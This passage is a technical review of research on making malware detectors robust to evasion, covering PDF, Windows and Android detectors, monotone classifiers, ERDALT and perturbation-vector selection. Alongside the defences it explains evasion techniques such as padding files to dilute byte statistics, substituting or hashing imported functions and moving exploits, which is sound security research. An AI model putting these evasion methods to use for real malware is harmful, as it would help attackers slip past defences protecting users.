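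The method needs no sandbox or list of conserved features, but it relies on statistics from benign files. If a feature hardly varies among them, the simulated attacker is penalized heavily for changing it, even if a malware author could change it in a minute. The detector then gets little training against that change. This is a milder form of the problem that made l1 selection choose the wrong features.

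Erdemir and colleagues also tested the extreme case on Windows malware by allowing changes during training only to the feature groups that their test attacks were known to affect. This generally worked best, and weighting feature changes using benign files usually came closest to it. A designer would rarely know future attacks so precisely.

### Later attacks on PDF detectors

Chen, Wang, She and Jana trained a neural network to keep classifying a malicious PDF as malicious whatever an attacker does within any one branch directly below the Catalog in the file's tree. Hidost's features cover 42 of these branches. One rule covers deletions and another covers insertions. A method called symbolic interval analysis calculates limits on the network's output for every feature list that a rule allows, and the training improves the worst case. This doesn't require running attacks, and unlike an approach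 based on conserved features, it doesn't require working out which features the malware needs.

Chen and colleagues proved, file by file, that 99.68% of the malicious test files would stay detected after any deletion within one branch, and 91.86% after any insertion within one branch. Their network's false positive rate was 0.56%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary network.

The proofs do not apply to an attacker who edits several branches, so Chen and colleagues also ran an improved version of EvadeML that could edit any number of them. It eventually got every malicious file past the robust network, but the last file needed changes to 475 features, compared with 133 for the last file to get past the ordinary network. Attacking each network took between three days and two weeks.

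They then designed attacks with knowledge of each defence. One spreads its edits over many branches, which the proofs don't cover. Another moves the exploit from one place that triggers it to another. They combined the two against their strongest network, which had a false positive rate of 1.89% and which they had also trained to withstand any number of insertions. After three weeks, 56% of the files had evaded it.

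Tong and colleagues' definition of a conserved feature allows attackers to move the exploit. The standard EvadeML has no edit that does this, so Chen and colleagues had to add one. The scores of 87% and 100% with conserved features fixed are therefore weak evidence of how SL2013 and Hidost would perform against this attack. Chen and colleagues did not test either detector.

Liu and colleagues attacked the released Hidost model with a gradient-based search that flipped feature values freely, and the model still detected 94% of malicious files. A genetic search that used only the model's scores lowered detection to 71%, so the 94% was due more to a weak search than to a strong model. Neither attack produced actual PDFs, and some of the altered feature lists may have deleted the exploit. Against Reverse Mimicry, which uses real files, the model caught a little over half. In Chen and colleagues'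 earlier Reverse Mimicry test, their strongest network caught 50.8% of files, and a detector whose score never falls when feature values rise caught 48.8%.

Liu and colleagues' own detector caught all of its Reverse Mimicry files and flagged only 0.07% of benign files in the Contagio test. It turns each PDF object into a short standard description, encodes the descriptions with a language model, and classifies the network of references between objects. Because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of paths, it doesn't ignore objects at rare paths, which is the gap that Reverse Mimicry exploits. With a language model trained on 20,000 PDFs, however, the detector caught only 42% of the attack files. It caught all of them when the language model was trained on 65,000 PDFs, which included, without labels, the newer PDFs that Liu and colleagues used to test accuracy. They did not run EvadeML against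 the detector, and the other attacks they tried changed its internal representation of a PDF without producing a file.

EvadeML is still in use ten years after its release. The code for *VAPD* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2025), a PDF detector that looks for anomalies, includes it along with Contagio files and a modified version of Hidost's feature extraction. *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis, argues that keyword features like PDFrate's remain fundamentally vulnerable to structural edits that keep a file working. It replaces them with statistics on the file's bytes, including 17 new features that its author designed by reasoning about what attackers could do.

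## Windows program features that an attacker can only increase

Compiled Windows programs often crash when someone removes a part, so deletion tests like those on PDFs would reveal little about them. Attackers can easily add imports, sections or data to a finished program, but for the same reason they can seldom remove anything safely. A designer can therefore use monotone features, which the attacker's changes can raise but never lower. If the classifier is also monotone, meaning its malice score never falls when a feature value rises, attackers gain nothing by adding to the program.

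### What a monotone classifier gives up

The example below uses invented weights and two classifiers that label a program malicious at a score of 2 or more. The malware is packed, meaning its author used a tool that keeps the program compressed or encrypted until it runs. To evade detection, the attacker adds two imports that are common in ordinary software.

| Feature | Original malware | With two added imports | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
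|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes at least 32 files | 1 | 1 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Packed | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Imports a printing library | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Imports a file-dialog library | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ordinary score | 3 | 1 | | |
| Monotone score | 2.5 | 2.5 | | |

The additions get the malware past the ordinary classifier but don't affect the monotone one. However, a legitimate installer could also be packed, write many files and import both libraries. Its features would match those of the altered malware, so the monotone classifier would flag it too. Raising the threshold above 2.5 would clear the installer but also miss the original malware. Monotone classifiers lose accuracy in this way because no feature can count as evidence that a program is harmless.

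### The first monotone malware detector

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) started with about 200,000 features that earlier researchers had taken from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products and runs them in a sandbox. The features therefore covered both what the program files contained and what the programs did when they ran.

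Incer and colleagues examined the 13 feature categories by hand to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They dropped five categories, including header metadata and the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can easily change these to almost anything. They kept the other eight but had to rewrite many of the features in them.

| Original feature | Cheap change | Monotone version |
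|---|---|---|
| Separate features for libraries loaded statically (listed in the file) and dynamically (while running) | Swap one kind of import for the other | 1 if the program imports the library either way |
| Which packer the author used | Switch packers | 1 if the program uses any packer |
| Number of files opened, written or deleted | Add operations | A yes/no feature for each power of two, such as "at least 32" |
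| Who signed the program | Remove a signature, or sign with a new key | 1 if a given trusted signer has not signed it |

Merging the two kinds of import has the same purpose as Li and Vorobeychik's merging of synonyms. The signature feature is reversed so that removing a signature increases the feature's value. Incer and colleagues counted a signer as trusted only if it had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and they recognised it as a well-known organisation.

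About 100,000 features remained. The data covered 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. A program counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. They used boosted decision trees, with a constraint that stops a tree from giving a lower score to the branch with the higher feature value.

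The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the original features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The gap ranged from 8 points in the July 2013 test to 20 in the June 2014 test. The two detectors differ in both features and classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

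Nobody attacked the detector. Its security rests on a mathematical guarantee, which depends on the researchers' judgements about what attackers can easily do. Some of those judgements are open to question. For example, the researchers treated file accesses as hard to remove because removing one might break the malware, but they acknowledged that an attacker may find another way to do the same thing.

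The feature the trees used most often in the November 2013 test was a warning from the security company Symantec about programs that had run on few other computers. An attacker cannot clear this warning by editing the file, but a new legitimate program may trigger it too.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by flagging a program if either the monotone or the ordinary detector flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and attackers could not lower that figure by adding to their programs. The other 17 percentage points came from the ordinary detector, which an attacker could still evade.

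Microsoft adopted the same arrangement. In a 2019 post, it described adding monotone classifiers to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, alongside the existing ones. The new classifiers caught less malware overall than the existing ones, but on about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other classifier caught.

Microsoft also reported that several malware families carried valid signatures, often because attackers had impersonated real businesses to obtain certificates. Microsoft's monotone classifiers ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues used a trusted list that would exclude a newly impersonated business, but an attacker who stole a listed company's signing key could lower a feature that the researchers had treated as impossible to lower.

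### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Pierre-François Gimenez, Sarath Sivaprasad and Mario Fritz turned this reasoning into a general theory. They limit the kinds of change an attacker can make, whereas many defences against evasion assume that the changes are small. They reject that assumption for malware because a victim never looks at the program's bytes and the attacker can add as many as necessary.

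Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding a section or an unused import. For two programs P and P′, the notation

P ≤ᴹ P′

means that the attacker can turn P into P′ using transformations in M, in any number. Every program stands in this relation to itself, and if P leads to P′ and P′ leads to P″, then P leads to P″. Many pairs of programs are unrelated, because neither can become the other. Some pairs are related in both directions, for instance when an attacker can swap one function for an equivalent and swap it back.

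As before, φ converts a program into its feature list and f gives that list a malice score. The detector labels a program malicious if the score is at least τ. Gimenez and colleagues call the detector robust if, whenever P ≤ᴹ P′:

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

A detector is robust if no sequence of transformations available to the attacker turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. A robust detector is not necessarily accurate, since one that flags every program is perfectly robust.

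Their Proposition 1 states that a monotone feature mapping with a monotone classifier is robust. A monotone mapping ensures that if the attacker can turn P into P′, no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P. A monotone classifier then gives P′ a score at least as high as that of P, so if P scored above the threshold, P′ does too.

The guarantee holds only if adding to a program never lowers a feature's value and the classifier never lowers its score when a feature's value rises.

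### Why the usual Windows features break the rule

Most research on Windows malware uses features that fail the condition on the mapping. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, published features from 1.1 million programs, in eight groups:

- general file information, such as size and number of imports
- header fields
- imported functions
- exported functions
- the name, size and entropy of each section (entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are)
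- a histogram of byte values
- a histogram that combines byte values with local entropy
- statistics about readable text

There are too many function names for each to have its own feature, so EMBER assigns the names to a fixed number of bins, with 1,024 for imported functions. The format has since changed, but *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) still uses a version with 2,381 features.

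An attacker can lower values in a normalized byte histogram without removing any bytes. Anderson and Roth's raw data contains the count of each byte value, but their code divides the counts by the total to produce the classifier's input. Suppose a program has 10,000 bytes, of which 3,000 have the value 255. If an attacker appends 20,000 zeros, the count for 255 is still 3,000, but its share falls from 30% to 10%. A classifier that treats a high share as suspicious will give the padded program a lower score.

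Averages have the same weakness. EMBER records the average length of a program's text strings, which an attacker can lower by adding short ones. An attacker can also change some yes/no features from yes to no. Incer and colleagues dropped features that recorded sequences of Windows function calls, because an attacker can break a sequence by inserting a harmless call in the middle.

Using raw counts would restore monotonicity, but large programs have high counts of almost everything, so a monotone classifier would have to treat size as either irrelevant or suspicious.

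### How much does the converse prove?

Proposition 2 of Gimenez and colleagues goes in the other direction. It states that for any robust detector there are functions g and h such that

f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P))))

for every program P, where applying h and then f amounts to a monotone classifier. The function g re-maps the original features to new ones, so every robust detector becomes a monotone classifier on re-mapped features.

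The proof builds g from the detector's own scores. It ranks all feature lists by their score under f, and g maps each list to a value that rises with its rank. The function h maps that value back to any list with the same rank. The simplest choice for g is f itself. The only new feature is then the detector's score, which the "monotone classifier" returns unchanged. Any detector can be rewritten this way, whether or not it is robust, so its robustness depends entirely on the re-mapping.

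Robustness is supposed to guarantee that an attacker cannot lower the new, re-mapped features. The proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls under the available transformations, but the definition of robustness covers only the verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector is still robust if an attacker can lower a program's score from 0.9 to 0.7. The re-mapped feature then falls too, so it is not monotone.

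The result becomes correct if g is 1 when the detector labels the program malicious and 0 otherwise. Robustness then means exactly that the attacker cannot change g from 1 to 0. The corrected result is modest, since it amounts to treating the detector's verdict as a monotone feature.

The proposition shows that a designer can consider only monotone classifiers on re-mapped features without ruling out any robust set of verdicts, but it doesn't help the designer find good features. This motivates ERDALT, the paper's method for learning a re-mapping from examples of attacks.

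*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the paper as showing that monotonicity is both sufficient and necessary for robustness to additions, but it is necessary only after the re-mapping. On the original features, a robust detector can use a value in any way if the attacker can neither raise nor lower it. For example, the detector can count a high value as a sign that the program is harmless.

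### Forty features chosen by hand

To test Proposition 1, Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code should find hard to lower. Some are signs of tampering, such as a missing signature or a change to the DOS stub, a small leftover program at the start of every Windows executable. Others are quantities that additions can only raise, including the number of sections, the number of statically imported functions and the total entropy of a section. Appending identical bytes can lower a section's average entropy per byte, but not its total entropy.

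They could not use the EMBER collection itself because it contains features but not the programs. They trained on 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 benign ones. The test set had 4,611 benign programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 families that were not in the training set.

For each detector, the test ran eight attacks on each of 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks came from secml-malware, a software package that edits real Windows programs without changing what they do. The attacks needed only the detector's output. Robustness in the table is the share of programs for which all eight attacks failed.

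| Classifier | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |

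The choice of features mattered far more than monotonicity. With the 40 features, every classifier was at least 93.5% robust, including nearest neighbour, which the attacks always defeated when it used the EMBER features. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, which had no monotone constraint. Switching from the EMBER features to the 40 features lowered the random forest's AUC by 1.6 percentage points and cut the number of programs that evaded it from 38 to 3.

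On EMBER, the monotone neural network was less robust than the ordinary one. Monotonicity offers no protection when an attacker can lower feature values by adding to a program, and it may reduce robustness by making the network rely on high values that the attacker can dilute. For boosted trees, the difference of 1.5 points is too small to be meaningful with 200 programs.

The 40 features also made the monotone classifiers much less accurate. An AUC of 69.0% is poor, since guessing gives 50%, and the ordinary network reached 89.9% with the same features and the same perfect robustness score. Most of the features that the paper describes are general quantities, such as the numbers of sections and imports, which are also high in large legitimate programs. A monotone classifier must rate such a program at least as suspicious as a small piece of malware with lower values. Incer and colleagues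 had thousands of more specific features, such as whether a program writes to a particular file, which may explain why their detector lost less accuracy.

Herzog and colleagues found some support for this explanation in a test on Android apps. For 32% of the malware, a monotone detector with a fixed list of 10,000 features would have to score some benign app at least as high. With every feature string, this fell to 3%. None of the attacks, which added code from benign apps, evaded a monotone detector. But monotone boosted trees of the kind that Incer and colleagues used still had an F1 score 37.2% lower than their unconstrained equivalent. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best monotone detector, MalSets, scored 20.2% lower than its unconstrained version.

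The ordinary and monotone networks both had perfect robustness scores in the Windows test, but only the monotone network is guaranteed never to lower a program's malware score when an attacker adds to the program. The attacks in the test were general-purpose and had a short time limit. If the ordinary network treated extra sections or imports as a sign of a harmless program, an attacker who knew the 40 features could add them until the score fell. Even for the eight attacks tested, zero successes in 200 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

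### Are any features out of the attacker's reach?

Gimenez and colleagues also considered building a robust detector by training any classifier on only the features that attackers find hard to change. They dismissed this approach for malware because an attacker can alter almost every static feature, at least partly, by adding useless material. This seems to contradict Tong and colleagues, who found conserved features in PDFs.

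The two claims are mostly compatible, because they concern different directions of change. Tong and colleagues showed that attackers could not delete certain objects without breaking the malware, while Gimenez and colleagues point out that attackers can add almost anything. In files that need such an object, a yes/no feature that records it is already 1, and an attacker can't raise it or lower it on its own, so the feature is monotone for those files. Other files may lack the object, but an attacker can add it. A monotone classifier handles both cases, whereas an ordinary classifier could treat the added object as a sign of a harmless file.

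Both approaches are weak against substitution. An attacker who replaces the Windows function CreateFile with CreateFileEx lowers one feature and raises another, so neither feature is monotone, even if the malware needs one of the two functions. Counting all imported functions avoids this problem because the total stays the same, but the count doesn't show which functions the program uses. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of substitution to evade a monotone PDF detector, by moving exploits between trigger points.

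The 40 features also depend on the attacker lacking the source code. Gimenez and colleagues argue that this is realistic for criminals who rent malware as a service and receive only the finished program. The malware's developers do have the source code, so they can rebuild the program with fewer imports or sections, and may do so for all their customers at once. Proposition 1 is still true, but its condition on the mapping fails because the set M now includes transformations that lower the features.

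Packing may undermine the assumption even for attackers without source code. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on Windows malware detectors, notes that packing can destroy a program's original static features. A packed file need not list the functions that the hidden program imports, so the number of static imports can fall. Incer and colleagues partly addressed this by treating any packer as suspicious and recording the libraries that a program loaded in the sandbox. A detector that reads only the file has no record of what the program loads after unpacking.

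## Learning from attack examples which Windows features to keep

Gimenez and colleagues chose their 40 Windows features by hand, and they acknowledge that doing the same for another kind of file would require an expert. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* also describes two methods that use examples of attacks instead of an expert. Perturbation-vector selection drops every feature whose value a known attack has lowered. ERDALT learns to combine features into new ones that known attacks do not lower, and passes these to a monotone classifier.

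### Dropping what attacks have lowered

Each example is a pair of programs, the original malware P and an edited version P′ that behaves the same way. The perturbation vector is the change in the features:

δ = φ(P′) − φ(P)

Perturbation-vector selection collects these vectors from many attacks and drops every feature with a negative entry in any of them. The vectors below are invented examples for three edits: appending a section, replacing a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx, and the reverse.

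| Feature | Append a section | CreateFile to CreateFileEx | CreateFileEx to CreateFile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sections | +1 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| Share of bytes with the value 255 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | Dropped |
| Count of CreateFile | 0 | −1 | +1 | Dropped |
| Count of CreateFileEx | 0 | +1 | −1 | Dropped |

The remaining features appear monotone in the attack examples, so a monotone classifier that uses them is robust to those attacks. This works without anyone knowing what the features mean.

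This rule is much stricter than Tong and colleagues' deletion test for PDFs, which kept a feature if slightly more than a quarter of the files containing it needed it. Here, a feature is dropped if even one attack changes it. Tong and colleagues also checked whether malware still worked without a feature, whereas a perturbation vector records only what an attack tool happened to change.

The strict rule discards useful information. It removes both counts, so the detector cannot tell that the program opens files, even though neither replacement changes their sum (−1 + 1 = 0). The rule also drops features that attacks only ever lower. Incer and colleagues kept such a feature by reversing it, so that removing a trusted signature raised its value.

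### How ERDALT combines features

ERDALT stands for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation". Its first part is a linear layer L, which turns the original features into new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. A neural network then classifies the program, under a constraint that its malice score never falls when a new feature rises. Training adjusts both parts together to reduce three losses:

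- l₁ is the ordinary penalty for classification errors.
- l₂ penalises the linear layer when L(δ) has a negative entry, which means that an attack has lowered a new feature.
- l₃ pushes the layer's weights towards a diagonal matrix, in which each new feature is a multiple of one original feature.

Suppose a new feature gives the CreateFile count a weight of 1 and the CreateFileEx count a weight of 0. Replacing one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx then changes the new feature by 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1, which l₂ penalises. If both counts have a weight of 1, the change is −1 + 1 = 0, so there is no penalty. Li and Vorobeychik needed a list of interchangeable words to merge features this way, but ERDALT can learn to merge them from attacks. If attacks only lower a feature, ERDALT can also give it a negative weight, so that attacks only raise the new feature.

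If l₃ made the matrix exactly diagonal, ERDALT would do little more than perturbation-vector selection, and it would have to give zero weight to any feature that some attacks raise and others lower. Because l₃ is only a penalty, the layer can still sum features where that improves detection.

### The proof and its main assumption

The robustness proof assumes that the attacker's available edits can produce only a finite set of perturbation vectors, all of them known during training.

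1. Each edit starts from the program that the previous one produced, so the total change in the features is the sum of the individual changes, δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ.
2. Each of these changes belongs to the known set.
3. Since L is linear, the total change in the new features is L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ).
4. The training constraint makes every term zero or positive, so no new feature has fallen.
5. The classifier is monotone, so its malice score has not fallen either.

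The third step would fail if the layer had an activation function, the non-linear operation that usually follows a neural network layer. The proof covers any number of edits in any order.

To simplify the learning, Gimenez and colleagues assume that an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program. This works for counts of function calls but not for yes/no features. For example, if a program already imports both CreateFile and another function, removing CreateFile changes their yes/no features by −1 and 0, so the sum falls from 2 to 1. A feature that records whether at least one is present would stay at 1, but no linear layer can compute it from the two original features.

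Byte shares are harder to handle because the vectors vary with the program's size and contents. Adding 20,000 zeros can cut one byte value's share from 30% to 10% in a 10,000-byte program, but only from 30% to 25% in a 100,000-byte program. A collection of examples will therefore miss most of the vectors. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), which also studies attacks on Windows programs, defines the attacker's permitted changes separately for each program.

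In addition, l₂ only discourages negative outputs, so training may leave some in place. The guarantee applies to an ideal ERDALT that has seen every possible change and satisfies the constraint exactly. The version that Gimenez and colleagues trained is robust only empirically, as its name indicates.

### Results with 1,033 attack examples

They gave each method the EMBER features and 1,033 attack examples. One method was adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malicious programs for which all eight attacks failed, as in their test of the hand-picked features.

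| Protection | Classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| None | Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Perturbation-vector selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Perturbation-vector selection | Boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
| Perturbation-vector selection | Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
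| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Adversarial training | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

For the random forest, perturbation-vector selection lowered the AUC by one percentage point and stopped every attack in the test. It also did slightly better than the 40 hand-picked features, which gave the forest an AUC of 94.6% and a robustness of 98.5%. An automatic procedure that uses no knowledge of Windows therefore did as well as expert selection, at least against these attacks.

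ERDALT's results are less impressive. The figures don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025) that ERDALT outperformed adversarial training. Eight of the 200 programs evaded ERDALT and about ten evaded the adversarially trained detectors, a difference too small to be meaningful. Adversarial training gave the ordinary forest and boosted trees an AUC 4.6 points higher. Combining the two methods stopped every attack but lowered AUC to 85.5%, below that of any detector trained after perturbation-vector selection.

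All these accuracy figures are AUCs, not detection rates at low false positive rates.

### What 100% means for a random forest

The forest's perfect score in testing does not guarantee that it will resist every attack. Like the ordinary network with the hand-picked features, it may treat a high value of some feature as a sign that a program is harmless. For example, if it learned that programs with many exported functions (functions that other programs can call) are usually legitimate, an attacker could add exports to make malware look legitimate.

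The monotone boosted trees do have a guarantee, because they satisfy both conditions of Proposition 1 for the recorded attacks and any combination of them that moves each feature in the same direction. They also had a lower AUC, 86.7% compared with 93.8% for ordinary boosted trees with the same features. The eight attacks could not show any benefit from the guarantee, because neither version let any program through.

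The guarantee is meant for attacks that only add material, such as the injected function imports in *Learning to Look Benign* (2026).

### Which part of ERDALT did the work?

Gimenez and colleagues removed ERDALT's two parts in turn to measure what each contributed.

| Linear layer | Monotone classifier | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
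| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the linear layer. Adding it to the ordinary network cut the number of programs that evaded detection from 36 to 18 and raised AUC, probably because it discarded or combined features that were easy to change. Making the network monotone without the linear layer worsened both measures, but with the linear layer, it cut evasions from 18 to 8 and lowered AUC by 1.3 points. A monotone classifier needs inputs that attackers can't lower, and the linear layer supplied more of them.

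The two methods also kept different features. The percentages below are shares of each EMBER group.

| Feature group | Kept by perturbation-vector selection | Kept by ERDALT | Kept by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte statistics | 0% | 84.9% | 0% |
| Text strings | 1.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| General file information | 30.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Header fields | 77.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| Sections | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% |
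| Imports | 44.5% | 66.5% | 22.2% |
| Exports | 100% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Data directories (locations and sizes of standard tables) | 46.7% | 90.0% | 43.3% |

The attacks lowered every byte feature and nearly every string feature at least once, so feature selection removed almost all of them. ERDALT kept most of these features as parts of combinations. These combinations may be its weakest point, because how much an attack changes a byte's share of a file depends on the program. A combination that was safe for the 1,033 examples may not be safe for a new file.

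Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT's features as roughly a superset of those chosen by perturbation-vector selection. That is true for strings and general file information but not for imports, the largest group. ERDALT dropped half the imports that selection had kept. It also dropped half the exports, probably because they didn't help separate malware from harmless programs.

Attacks lowered more than half the import features, even though they mostly add material. This is probably because EMBER's code gives each imported name a plus or minus sign as well as a bin, so an added import can lower the value of its bin.

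### Attacks outside the toolkit

Perturbation-vector selection kept every export feature. A simple explanation is that the attacks in the collection did not change exports, though attackers may also be unable to lower these features. The method cannot distinguish a feature that is hard to change from one that the collected attacks did not target. The 100% robustness scores don't resolve this, because the training examples and the test attacks both came from secml-malware. The scores show that selection works against more attacks of the same kinds as its training examples.

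Features selected using a collection of attacks can fail against a single edit that the collection doesn't include. Aditya Sood, a security engineering executive at the company Aryaka, told Help Net Security that the malware families TrickBot and PlugX use API hashing. The malware stores a hash (a short code calculated from a function's name) instead of the name, and finds the function by matching hashes while it runs. If an attacker hides CreateFile this way, its count falls by 1 and no other function's count rises. The sum of the CreateFile and CreateFileEx counts, which doesn't change when an attacker replaces one function with the other, therefore falls too.

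A designer could add hashed malware to the examples, and ERDALT would have to give up the sum or find something else that rises to balance it. Sood regards ERDALT as an additional layer of defence that isn't foolproof. Like the 40 hand-picked features, the learned ones rely on the attacker not having the source code.

The selection is also specific to one version of the features. In the latest EMBER format, Joyce and colleagues added every entry in the DOS header, details of digital signatures and 88 features for errors and warnings. A designer who adopts this format has to extract new perturbation vectors, because attacks that did not affect the old features may change the new ones. For instance, one common attack overwrites almost the whole DOS header.

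Other tools could provide more varied examples. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* uses MAB-malware, in which a reinforcement-learning agent searches for sequences of edits that evade the detector. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trains detectors on features from real programs rewritten by the MalGuise attack. Whether a rewritten program evades a detector depends on the detection threshold, so the paper runs MalGuise at three false positive rates and pools the programs that evaded detection. The same concern applies to perturbation vectors, because examples produced by searching against one detector mostly show the changes that detector was weak to.

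A common test would help, but the largest recent one does not include these methods. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors trained on the same set of about 600,000 programs. The attacks modified 5,000 unpacked malicious programs in three ways: overwriting the DOS header, inserting content before the first section, and injecting sections taken from harmless programs. The robustness score, from 0 to 1, averages detection over attacks of increasing size.

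Boosted trees with the full EMBER feature set scored 0.80, the highest of any detector. A neural network that reads raw bytes scored 0.79, but MalConv, another well-known network of this kind, scored 0.18. Ponte and colleagues conclude that features designed by experts are still valuable for resisting attacks. The benchmark includes no monotone detector and none with features selected for robustness, so it doesn't show how much selection would add to the boosted trees' score.

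### Learning stable features without attack examples

Other recent methods try to build resistance into the way the detector reads its features, so that they don't need a collection of attacks. The one closest to ERDALT is MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues tested on Android apps. Like ERDALT, it learns a mapping and puts a monotone classifier after it, but the mapping is not linear. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small neural network φ converts that list into scores on 200 channels. For a program with the set of features S, each channel keeps only the highest score that any feature produces:

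r(S) = max over s in S of φ(e(s))

Here e is the text encoder. Adding a feature cannot lower this maximum, whatever φ has learned. The final classifier has no negative weights, so the malice score cannot fall either. This guarantee covers all additions, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas ERDALT's covers only the changes in its training examples.

Herzog and colleagues got a result consistent with ERDALT's ablation when they made only the last layer of an ordinary neural network monotone. The strongest attack still evaded the network every time, and the network's F1 score fell from 37.5% to 17.5%. The feature values that reached the last layer could still decrease, as they could in the monotone network on unmodified EMBER features.

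Import lists in Windows programs are also sets of names, so MalSets could in principle take them as input. Byte histograms and header fields are not sets, and Herzog and colleagues note that a Windows test would have to deal with packing, renamed sections and deleted content. MalSets has no guarantee for the CreateFile example, because replacing a name removes one as well as adding another. The two names look alike, so the encoder might give them similar numbers, which would limit the damage, but API hashing would remove the name altogether.

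*Towards Certified Malware Detection* instead uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to groups of EMBER features during training and again when classifying a program, then calculates how much noise the verdict can withstand. The smoothed classifier held up better than a standard one against artificial noise and against malware altered by transformations that rewrite code but preserve its structure. However, the groups were fixed in advance, and the paper leaves learning them to future work. The guarantee that a verdict will hold also covers only changes of limited size.

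*Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack that works on real programs against detectors that use behaviour recorded while a program runs, rather than the contents of its file. These detectors often use the sequence of functions that a program calls, a kind of feature that Incer and colleagues dropped because inserted calls can break it.

*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps call sequences as features but allows gaps in them. The method first searches unaltered logs for behaviour units, the short runs of calls that best separate malicious from normal behaviour. Opening, reading and closing a file could form one unit. Given a new log, the detector keeps only the calls that belong to a complete unit, even if other calls separate them. In the paper's example, the units are D-C-H, B-G-A and D-F, and the log is D-E-B-G-E-C-H-A. The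 log contains the first two units, so the detector drops both E calls and reads D-B-G-C-H-A.

Whether a log contains a unit, with gaps allowed, is a monotone feature because inserting calls can't remove a unit that is already there. But the rest of the detector is a transformer, a type of neural network that is not monotone, so inserting calls could still help malware evade the detector.

Zhan and colleagues tested their detector on call logs from Android apps, not Windows programs, and inserted artificial fragments that resembled normal behaviour. At an injection rate of 40%, the F1 score of an older detector, DeepLog, fell from 98.7% to 75.3%, while their detector's score fell by 6% in the worst case. A detector with adversarial training lost 11.4%. Filtering the logs through behaviour units also improved every older detector they tried, which suggests that the choice of features accounts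 for much of the gain.

The simulated attacker inserted fragments at random positions and didn't know which units the detector looked for. An attacker who knew could insert complete units that are typical of normal software, and the filter would keep them. The researchers also edited the logs directly, without building apps that would produce the edited logs.

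## Android app features tested against rewritten apps

Perturbation-vector selection and ERDALT were tested only against attacks from the toolkit that supplied their training examples. In harder tests on Android, researchers who knew all of the detector's features and weights rewrote thousands of real malicious apps. Most of these tests target DREBIN, a 2014 detector that analyzes an app's files without running it.

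### What DREBIN records

An Android app is a compressed archive that includes a manifest, which describes the app to the operating system, and a file of compiled code. DREBIN collects text strings from both files and records 1 for each string that is present and 0 for each that is absent. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) lists eight sets of these features.

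| Source | Feature set | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | Hardware the app asks for, such as a touchscreen |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | What the app asks to do, such as send text messages |
| Manifest | Application components | Names of the app's screens and background services |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | Events the app responds to, such as the phone starting up |
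| Code | Restricted API calls | Calls to system functions that require a permission |
| Code | Used permissions | Permissions that the code makes use of |
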